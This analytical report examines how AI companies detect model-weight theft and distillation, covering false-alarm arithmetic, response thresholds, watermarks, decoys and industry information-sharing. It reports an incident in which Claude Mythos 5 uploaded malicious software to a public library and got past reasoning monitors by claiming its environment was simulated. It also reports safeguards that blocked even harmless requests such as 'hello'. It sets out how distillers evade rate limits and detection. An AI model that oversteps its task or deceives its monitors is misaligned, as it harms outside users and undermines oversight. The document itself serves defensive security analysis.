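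The new rules for responding may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause whatever caused the alert unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, uncertainty on June 27 would have been a reason to stop the test.

Responding within an hour is fast by most companies' standards, but much or all of a model's weights could be copied in that time if transfers were unrestricted. At one gigabit a second, 45 percent of a terabyte could be copied in an hour. At 10 gigabits a second, the whole terabyte could be copied in less than 30 minutes. OpenAI is also restricting its research systems to a short list of approved outside connections, which should give its staff more time to respond.

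## How many false alarms would there be, and what do they cost?

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff must pause whatever set off a severe alert unless they can quickly show that it was a false alarm. A company can tolerate such a rule only if false alarms are fairly uncommon. How common they are depends on how rare theft is, as well as on how good the detector is.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most positive results are false alarms because the disease is so rare. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

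Bayes' theorem gives the precision of any alarm:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of real thefts that raise an alarm.

Axelsson applied this to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. The network logged a million records a day, which Axelsson grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events were break-ins.

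| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | About two-thirds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Missing 30 percent of the break-ins barely lowers the precision, but a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate lowers it drastically. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. Of the detectors with published test results at the time, those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this network, while some that looked for known attacks came close to the rate it needed.

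Those detectors are more than 25 years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson also acknowledged that the example is unfavorable to anomaly detectors. An intruder who uses someone else's account for weeks leaves traces in many events, and the detector needs to notice only some of them.

### The same detector on accounts and on staff

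Suppose a company has a detector that catches 90 percent of thefts and flags 0.1 percent of innocent cases. It first runs the detector once on each of its 10 million customer accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, about as many as in the first count of Alibaba's campaign. It then runs a detector with the same rates every day on each of its 3,000 staff, among whom there is an average of one theft every five years.

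| Invented example | Customer accounts | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 10 million accounts | 1,095,000 person-days a year |
| Real cases among them | 25,000 | 0.2 a year |
| True alarms | 22,500 | 0.18 a year |
| False alarms | 9,975 | 1,095 a year |
| Precision | 69% | About 1 in 6,000 |

The accounts produce far more false alarms than the staff do, but an investigator who opens an account alarm will probably find fraud. An investigator who handles the staff alarms will clear three innocent people a day and see a real theft about once every five and a half years.

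It is easier to see why if one works with odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, in both cases, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 900. The odds that an account is fraudulent start at 1 to 399, and an alarm raises them to a little over 2 to 1. The odds that a given employee is stealing on a given day start at about 1 to 5.5 million, and an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 6,000.

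To reach 69 percent precision when monitoring its staff, the company would need a false-positive rate of about one in 14 million, or roughly one false alarm every 12 years. Verifying that rate would take centuries of records from a workforce of this size.

Narrowing the search is more realistic. Suppose 300 people leave the company each year, the company checks only each person's last 60 days, and half of all thefts happen in those days. The company would then get 18 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 200 would be real. It would miss the other half of the thefts, but its investigators could handle the alarms.

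The 69 percent precision for accounts is uncertain because the company doesn't know how many of its accounts are fraudulent. The precision would fall to 18 percent if there were only 2,500, and rise to 98 percent if 5 percent of all accounts broke the rules in some way. Running the detector every day would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000 in total, though many would be about the same unusual customers.

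### A rate per request is not a rate per account

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its reasoning-extraction classifier below 0.1 percent. 许 writes that this is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against helping to develop biological weapons. The classifier has blocked several kinds of extraction attempt, including requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. An honest user might make a similar request to share an explanation with a Spanish-speaking colleague.

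The figure is easy to misread, because it counts requests and a customer may send thousands of them. If f is the false-positive rate per request and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false block in n requests = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If exactly 0.1 percent of honest requests were blocked, a customer who sent 100 of them would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false block. The chance would be 63 percent after 1,000 requests and almost 100 percent after 10,000. If every honest customer in the example sent 1,000 requests and the company suspended anyone with a single block, it would suspend about 6.3 million of them. The true rate is below 0.1 percent, so the true figures are lower, but one blocked request is still poor grounds for closing an account.

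If the company instead flagged an account only after six blocks within 1,000 requests, it would flag about 0.06 percent of honest accounts, or some 6,000. A distiller who tries the same trick all day would reach six blocks within minutes.

This calculation fails if the errors repeatedly fall on the same people. If one honest customer in 1,000 has every request blocked and nobody else has any blocked, the rate per request is still 0.1 percent. Only about 10,000 accounts then have any false blocks, but their owners can't use the service, and the six-block rule would flag all of these accounts.

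Errors seem to cluster to some extent. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a complaint by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Fable 5 handed over to an older model at the start of essentially every session, even when the only message was "hello!". This is one user's account, and any of the model's safeguards could have caused the handover, since its checks also covered biology and hacking when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, called these checks "deliberately conservative" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless technical work.

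At that time, customers paid nothing for the text of a request that a classifier blocked before the model began to answer. On September 24 Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, but only where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If errors were evenly spread, an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests a month would pay for at most about ten wrongly blocked ones. A distiller whose extraction attempts mostly fail would still pay for nearly all of them.

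The charge therefore costs distillers much more than it costs the average honest customer. It is hardest on customers like Famulare, who may pay repeatedly for answers they never receive. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the effect on legitimate users, and that some developers had to update their software to work with its new defences. Refunding accounts that have many blocks and no other sign of abuse would remove most of the unfairness.

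### The cost of looking

Someone has to check a false alarm even if it harms nobody. Anthropic described this kind of work in unusual detail in September 2026, after searching its records for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests. The search shows how much material a company may have to review to find a few rare events, although it did not concern model theft or timing.

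The first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. It found three incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that this search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts.
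2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The second stage identified the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The initial scan removed 98 percent of the transcripts, but the rest still contained only one serious incident per 2.3 million. Spending five minutes on each remaining transcript would have taken more than 400 people a full year. Five minutes is optimistic, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

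An AI reviewer makes such a search affordable. At an assumed five cents per transcript, the second stage would have cost $460,000. The wider search found no further serious incidents, so Anthropic has more reason to believe it had already found them all.

How much review helps depends on how reliable the reviewer is. Anthropic separately tested new monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on incidents it already knew about. The monitors missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Cheap review reduces the cost of handling false alarms, but it can also dismiss a real case that comes with a plausible excuse.

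### Customers, researchers and analysts

If a false alarm leads Anthropic to suspend a small firm's account, a product that depends on Claude may go offline until someone at Anthropic answers an appeal. Researchers who test AI models are at particular risk of false alarms because they send thousands of odd requests, sometimes from several accounts, and may try to extract a model's reasoning to see whether the safeguards work. A company could reduce this risk by registering these researchers in advance.

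Even a correct alarm can hurt innocent people. Anthropic found a reseller network of 20,000 accounts, some of whose customers had nothing to do with distillation. Some of these customers may have believed they were buying legitimate access, and would lose it in the middle of their work when the accounts closed. Anthropic can hardly leave the network running for their sake, but it has good reason not to treat everyone who used it as a distiller.

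Correct alarms also cost the company money, because acting on them means losing paying customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's filing to go public and covers more than distillation. 许 reports that turning distillers away has cost Anthropic "meaningful" revenue, involving trillions of tokens, and that Anthropic thinks the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. A company that loses revenue this way may be tempted to exaggerate the problem of false alarms.

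Analysts who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the staff example, 99.98 percent of warnings are false. An analyst who has cleared 6,000 innocent colleagues may well clear the thief too, so the detector's 90 percent detection rate would overstate how often the company catches thieves.

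### Staff privacy and suspicion by nationality

The daily check of 3,000 staff would flag the average innocent employee about once every three years. If the alarms fell at random, an employee would have an 84 percent chance of at least one over five years. To clear someone, an investigator might read their messages, file history and door records, and could learn in passing that they are ill, looking for another job or helping to organise a union. Investigators could limit this intrusion by hiding names during the first review and revealing them only if the activity still looks suspicious.

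False alarms may affect some staff more than others. An employee with parents in Shanghai is more likely than most to travel to China, log in from there or take leave around the Lunar New Year. A timing detector could therefore flag this employee more often than colleagues, even if it has no data on anyone's nationality. A company can test for this by comparing false-positive rates between groups of staff, and can reduce the problem by including each person's usual travel and holidays in their baseline.

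Watching one nationality more closely is worse. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 employees have family ties to China and, purely for the sake of argument, that each is five times as likely as a colleague to steal. About one in 4,200 of them would then steal each year. Suppose the company also makes its detector more sensitive for this group, so that it catches 95 percent of their thefts instead of 90, but flags 0.5 percent of their innocent days instead of 0.1. Even with an assumption that favours profiling, the company would catch only one more thief about every 280 years, and it would have some 440 more false alarms a year.

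Such suspicion has harmed researchers in the United States. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job before a judge acquitted him.

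In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged under the China Initiative and found that nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage. This share doesn't prove bias, because a programme aimed at spying for China would probably charge many people with Chinese connections even if its prosecutors were fair. The official who ended the programme said he had seen no sign of prejudice in its decisions, but agreed that it had created a harmful perception that the standard for prosecuting people with ties to China was lower.

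AI companies have a practical reason to avoid repeating this, because they employ many Chinese-born researchers, and people who feel under suspicion may leave for a competitor or hesitate to report a security problem. Some thefts have had Chinese connections, including Linwei Ding's at Google, but the useful warning in his case was confidential files in a personal account, which would be suspicious whoever put them there.

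### When is it worth acting?

An alarm doesn't have to be probably right to justify a response. Let p be the probability that it is real, C the cost of acting against someone innocent, L the loss from a theft, and r the share of that loss that acting would avert. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is

pL

If it acts, it risks harming an innocent person and still suffers whatever part of the theft it can't prevent:

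(1 − p)C + p(1 − r)L

Acting is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. This happens when (1 − p)C is less than prL, or equivalently when

p > C / (C + rL)

Suppose wrongly suspending a customer does $1,000 of damage, and each fraudulent account contributes $4,000 to the loss from a distillation campaign. If suspending the account prevents a quarter of that loss, or $1,000, the threshold is 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000), or 50 percent. The account alarms in the example have a precision of 69 percent, so the company should suspend the accounts.

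But a thief with spare accounts may move the traffic to them. If suspending one account then averts only a tenth of its share of the loss, the threshold rises to 71 percent, and suspension falls just short of being worthwhile. A temporary limit on usage might avert as much loss and cost an honest customer only $50. Its threshold would be 50 / (50 + 400), or 11 percent, so the company could use it even if the precision were as low as 18 percent.

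The value of r also falls as a theft progresses. Once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, cutting off their access averts none of that loss, so r is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. An investigation could still identify the thief or prevent the next theft, but these are separate benefits with their own costs.

### Responding in steps

The rule favours starting with cheap measures and taking harsher ones only as the evidence grows. For the staff alarms, suppose a theft would cause a loss of $200 million, roughly the training cost RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, and that any of the responses below would avert half of that loss.

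| Response to a staff alarm | Assumed cost if the employee is innocent | Worth doing if the chance of theft exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst spends an hour on the logs | $100 | 1 in 1 million |
| A second person must approve the transfer before it continues | $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The company suspends the employee's access and interviews them | $50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The company accuses the employee publicly | $5 million | 1 in 21 |

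A staff alarm has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being real. That is enough to justify checking the logs and holding the transfer, but not suspending anyone.

Suppose the analyst then looks for an approved reason for the transfer and finds none in 90 percent of thefts and 1 percent of false alarms. A missing reason multiplies the odds of theft by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, and raises the chance to about 1 in 70. The company can now justify a suspension and an interview, though not a public accusation. It would suspend and interview someone about 11 times a year instead of 1,095. The second check has to use information that the first did not.

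许 reports that Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction. A customer who accidentally triggers the classifier once loses one answer, which is reasonable given the protection everyone gets.

When L is very large, the rule can look more certain than it is, because it treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed. That cost rises with the number of false alarms, so the company also needs a limit on the total. For example, if a theft would cost $1 billion, the threshold for suspending an employee falls to 1 in 10,000, and the rule implies that the company should suspend everyone its detector flags. That would cost about $55 million a year and avert an expected loss of $90 million, but a company of 3,000 people that carried out more than 1,000 suspensions a year would soon struggle to keep its staff.

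C should include harm that doesn't appear in the company's financial accounts. A wrongly accused employee may lose their career, and the employer may have to pay a settlement. A suspended customer may lose more business than the model company earns from them. If the company counts only its own costs, it will act too readily against people who can't easily complain.

Sometimes it is best to wait for another signal before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes a detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies". Waiting does little harm when a suspicious account sends 20 requests a day. It could be disastrous when a terabyte of data is leaving the company's network, so in that case the company should pause the transfer while it looks for more evidence.

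## Does timing still help against a thief who expects to be watched?

In the examples so far, thieves behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but real thieves adapt. For example, a thief who learns of a limit on each account can stay just below it and open a few more accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote their list of warning signs for American AI companies, but the list is public, so people in China can read it too.

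Distillers seem to have adapted already. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarises a House committee report on systems that hide where requests come from, spread them over thousands of fraudulent accounts and keep working when a provider restricts access. The committee also found that top listings for Claude on the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions, so a distiller who goes through a reseller can hide among many other buyers.

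A thief who knows the rules is less likely to set off an alarm. But staying below a limit means taking less, so a rule can slow a theft even if it never catches the thief.

### What it costs to stay unnoticed

Suppose a thief wants 30 million exchanges, about as many as in the first count of Alibaba's campaign. Suppose also that the company can find any group of linked accounts that sends more than 20,000 exchanges a day, and the thief knows this. A thief who keeps to the limit needs

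30,000,000 / 20,000 = 1,500 days

or just over four years. Few models stay worth copying for that long. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Meserole put the lead of American models over foreign ones at four to six months, down from 12 to 18. In six months the thief would have about 3.6 million exchanges, or 12 percent of the goal. Switching to each new model as it came out wouldn't help much, because the thief would never have more than 3.6 million replies that were less than six months old.

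| Exchanges a day | Time to collect 30 million | Share collected in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 (Alibaba's average in the first count) | 47 days | All |
| 200,000 (ten groups of accounts that the company fails to link) | 150 days | All |
| 60,000 (20,000 from each of three AI companies) | 16 months | 36% |
| 20,000 | 4.1 years | 12% |

The two middle rows show how a thief might get around the limit. The limit applies only to accounts the company manages to link, and one company can't see what the thief collects from another company.

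A thief also has to pay more to look ordinary. If an account costs $20 a month and can send 800 exchanges a day, a thief could get 640,000 exchanges a day from 800 accounts for $16,000 a month. If each account sent only 20 a day, like a typical customer, the thief would need 32,000 accounts at $640,000 a month. That is 40 times as much, but still small compared with the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. Resellers lower the cost further, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that some Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price.

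Cheap access is risky, though, because some resellers charge for a frontier model and secretly pass the requests to a cheaper one. A distiller who didn't notice could pay for replies from a model that anyone can download for free. Even so, a well-funded laboratory can probably afford the extra accounts and quality checks, but it can't recover the months it loses by going slowly.

A company can also use checks that don't depend on timing. In the earlier example, 25,000 of 10 million accounts were fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 accounts would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one fraudulent account, even if the fraudulent accounts were active at ordinary hours. Investigators would still have to recognise that account as fraudulent, but its payment details might then lead them to others.

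### When going slowly costs little

The 20,000-a-day limit would barely slow a thief who needs only a small, well-chosen collection. The DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February involved about 150,000 exchanges, which would take just over a week at that rate. Far fewer may be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, improved a small model's school mathematics by training it on another model's answers to 5,231 problems. A thief could collect one answer to each in under seven hours without exceeding the limit.

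Someone who buys saved conversations, as SenseTime did, doesn't need to send any requests. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. Uren describes the logs that resellers sell to model makers as a by-product of serving ordinary customers, so the traffic behind them looks ordinary.

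Uren concludes that American efforts to disrupt this market will have little effect, because it has many paying customers and adapts to restrictions. The argument is persuasive about access, but the AI company still decides what each reply contains. If the company shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, the resellers' logs will contain only that summary, which Anthropic found less useful for training than the full reasoning.

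Patient insiders are also hard to detect by timing. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 files from Google over a year, or about two per working day. For the engineer in the earlier example, who opens 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 15, two more would be only 0.13 standard deviations above the average. Insiders can work this slowly because they keep earning a salary, and design knowledge may stay useful for years.

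Copying weights slowly hurts a thief more, because the model becomes outdated during the copying. But a thief can reduce the delay by shrinking the file first. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about sixteenfold, and after some further training it lost only 1.6 percentage points on a general knowledge test. That ratio would cut a 93-day copy to about six days. Results on a small model may not carry over exactly to a frontier model, but a company shouldn't assume that a thief will have to copy the full-size file.

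### Links between accounts

To catch a careful thief, a company has to investigate smaller anomalies, so more of its alarms will be false. It therefore also needs evidence that the thief can't alter just by acting at a different time.

Payment and network records are usually the quickest to check because the company already has them. A shared payment card can show that two accounts active at different hours belong to the same customer.

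These links are weaker when a reseller is involved. Uren describes separate businesses that supply accounts, phone numbers and payment services to many customers. Two accounts that use the same payment service may therefore have nothing else in common. Honest customers also share details, for example when a university department pays for all its accounts with one card.

### Decoys

A decoy is a file or password with no real use, such as a folder that seems to contain an unreleased model, or the login details of an account nobody needs. Staff have no reason to touch it, so if someone does, the company has good reason to ask why.

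Decoys are especially useful against patient insiders. If a company hides 100 decoys among 50,000 documents, someone who copies 500 documents at random has about a 63 percent chance of taking at least one decoy, whether the copying takes an afternoon or a year.

But a real insider rarely copies files at random. Someone who knows the project well may recognise the decoys, and whoever planted them knows where they are. Backup programs, search tools and curious colleagues also cause false alarms by opening files they don't need. A decoy password causes fewer, because somebody has to try to log in with it. Neither kind of decoy helps against distillation, since a distiller only needs the model's replies.

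### Marks in stolen weights

A watermark in a model's weights can help to trace a stolen copy and date the theft. Brown and colleagues designed a forensic watermark that can hold 128 bits, enough to record a time and the data centre or server that held the copy. If the company later found the stolen weights, it could read the mark and search the logs from that place and period. Unusual activity too faint to raise an alarm at the time might then stand out, because investigators would have only a few days to examine instead of several years. The company could date the theft only to the interval between renewals of the mark.

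Computing the mark for one layer of a model took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The mark remained fully readable after the researchers trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, which is a small amount of training. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The company also has to obtain the weights to read the mark, and it may never get them if the thief uses them privately.

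*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark that appears in the text a model writes, so the company can detect it without access to the weights. The watermark carried over to a second model trained on the marked model's text. The detector flagged 79 to 81 percent of the second model's texts, compared with about 1.4 percent of texts from similar models trained on unmarked text.

Suppose the company accused someone only if the detector flagged at least five of ten texts. If the errors were independent, this rule would miss fewer than 1 percent of the copies and accuse fewer than one innocent model in a million. But the detector might repeatedly flag an innocent model with an unusual style, so the company would need to test the rule on many unrelated models first.

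### Traces in a rival's model

A distiller leaves with replies instead of weights, but those replies may affect how the new model writes. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for this influence by comparing the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from several models that might have been its teacher and measure how well each version of the suspect predicts that text:

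score = earlier version's average error − later version's average error

A high score means that the suspect's later version predicts a particular teacher's text much better than its earlier version did. Comparing the versions is necessary because some teachers' text is easy for almost any model to predict.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small models on known teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates almost every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. The method also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven models that other people had trained.

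Deciding whether the real teacher is among the candidates is harder. The test detected DeepSeek-R1's influence in six of the seven models and identified no teacher when the researchers took R1 off the list. In another test, they set the threshold without any examples from the real teacher and then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. An AI company should therefore be cautious about using a threshold that it tuned on other companies' models.

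The method also failed completely when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This would be a serious problem for outside investigators, who can't see the full reasoning of Claude or OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their own models' reasoning, but the method might still fail if the distiller had collected only answers or summaries.

Dates can support this kind of evidence. Rawat and colleagues found signs of R1's influence in Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using an earlier preview of QwQ as the baseline. The preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, so Alibaba had time to train QwQ-32B on R1's replies. DeepSeek allows such training, so this would not have been theft. In a disputed case, a match between the models and a burst of suspicious traffic in the right months would be much stronger evidence together than either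 alone.

Companies can also make their models' replies easier to trace. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose words that are especially likely to leave a recognisable mark in a model trained on them, and report little loss of quality. Evidence on how well such marks last is mixed. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that attempts strong enough to hide a mark also ruined the reasoning that made the text worth copying, while Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed marks.

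*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that marks can't help with replies a thief collected before the company began marking them. A laboratory may also have picked up marked text innocently from public web pages. The evidence usually arrives only when the rival releases its model.

### Testing defences against someone who adapts

The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter replies when they suspect distillation, to make the replies less useful for training. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined one such method, antidistillation sampling. In its original evaluation, the method cut the copying model's accuracy by about 40 percent and the original model's by about 20 percent.

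The original evaluation assumed that the thief would send each question once and train on the unedited replies. Libon and colleagues let the thief clean up the replies and send more requests. With twice as many requests, the copying model recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings they tested. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that the method's effect could disappear after the copying model was trained further.

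Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without stating what the attacker can do. They recommend specifying how many requests the attacker can send, how many different questions they have and which features of the service they can use. Otherwise a company may believe it is protected when it isn't, and put off finding something better. Altered replies also harm honest customers the company wrongly suspects, who may not know why their answers got worse.

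A claim about a timing alarm needs the same kind of detail. Saying that the alarm catches 90 percent of campaigns means little unless the company also says how many accounts the test campaigns used, how long they could wait and whether the people running them knew the rule. Libon and colleagues treat usage limits as one way to reduce the number of requests an attacker can make. Under the 20,000-a-day limit, a thief could make 3.6 million requests in six months, so the company could test the limit by seeing how good a model its own researchers can train with that many.

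### What companies already share

One company may see only part of a careful thief's activity, so the obvious remedy is for companies to share what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that these three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation.

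This channel is still limited. Meserole testified that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Amazon and Meta also belong to the forum, but as of August 2026 SpaceX's AI business and smaller developers did not.

Cooperation with the government is limited too. The White House promised in April to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, and the agencies' September warning began to do that. The administration had also proposed an information-sharing centre for AI in July 2025, but FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting up the centre.

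### What pooled timings could reveal

Suppose three AI companies and two cloud providers each see a group of accounts whose activity is two standard deviations above normal. Chance would produce a result this high about once in 44 tests, so none of the five would have much reason to act. If they could tell that the groups belonged together, the combined z-score would be

(2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / √5 = 4.5

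which chance would produce only about once in 300,000 tests, assuming that the five results were independent and normally distributed.

Rises in usage at different companies might not be independent. If OpenAI's service went down for an hour, many honest customers would switch to Claude and Gemini, just as a distiller might after a ban. The companies would need a shared record of outages and model releases before they could interpret a simultaneous rise.

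They would also need a way to match the groups. Just Security cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt get the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. But changing one word changes the code, so exact hashes would miss a distiller who varies the wording.

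To compare timing, the companies could start by sharing much less. When Anthropic bans a group of accounts, it could tell OpenAI and Google only when it did so. They could then check which of their own accounts repeatedly became busy after these bans. No customer's name or prompt would leave any company. A thief could avoid the match by waiting before moving the traffic, but would collect less in the meantime.

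### Objections to sharing

The competition objection is reasonable, because usage data can be commercially valuable. If OpenAI learned that a bank's traffic to Claude had tripled, its sales team could try to win the bank's business. US authorities said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but FDD notes that they made an exception for details that could reveal business plans or affect prices.

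The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they share information about certain AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for security, and the bill wouldn't protect exchanges of prices or costs. It would protect sharing information to identify and investigate a risk, so companies could probably share an alarm before they knew who had caused it.

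Just Security's article supports the bill and was written by people who advised its sponsors. It argues convincingly that federal agency guidance would not be enough, since private companies could still sue and state law would still apply. But the bill also covers agreements to delay or limit AI models, which are far more controversial than warnings about fraudulent accounts. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has called AI companies' request for an exemption to coordinate a slowdown "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such agreements need special protection. Congress could pass the information-sharing part on its own, and exchanging the times of account bans would do little to help anyone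 fix prices or exclude a rival.

Sharing also makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier example, 31 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers. If every AI company closed any account that another had flagged, an innocent customer could lose access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini because of one mistake. Each company should therefore investigate shared alarms and find evidence in its own records before banning anyone.

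The bill limits what companies may do with the information they receive. Its sponsors modelled it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but it lacks that act's requirement that companies remove irrelevant personal details before sharing. Congress should add that requirement, particularly because resellers' networks carry the private conversations of people who have nothing to do with distillation.

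Companies have even less reason to pool alarms about their own staff. The staff alarms in the earlier example included about 6,000 false ones for every real theft. If competitors exchanged such alarms, an engineer who copied files late one night for a good reason might be unable to get a job anywhere in the industry and never learn why.
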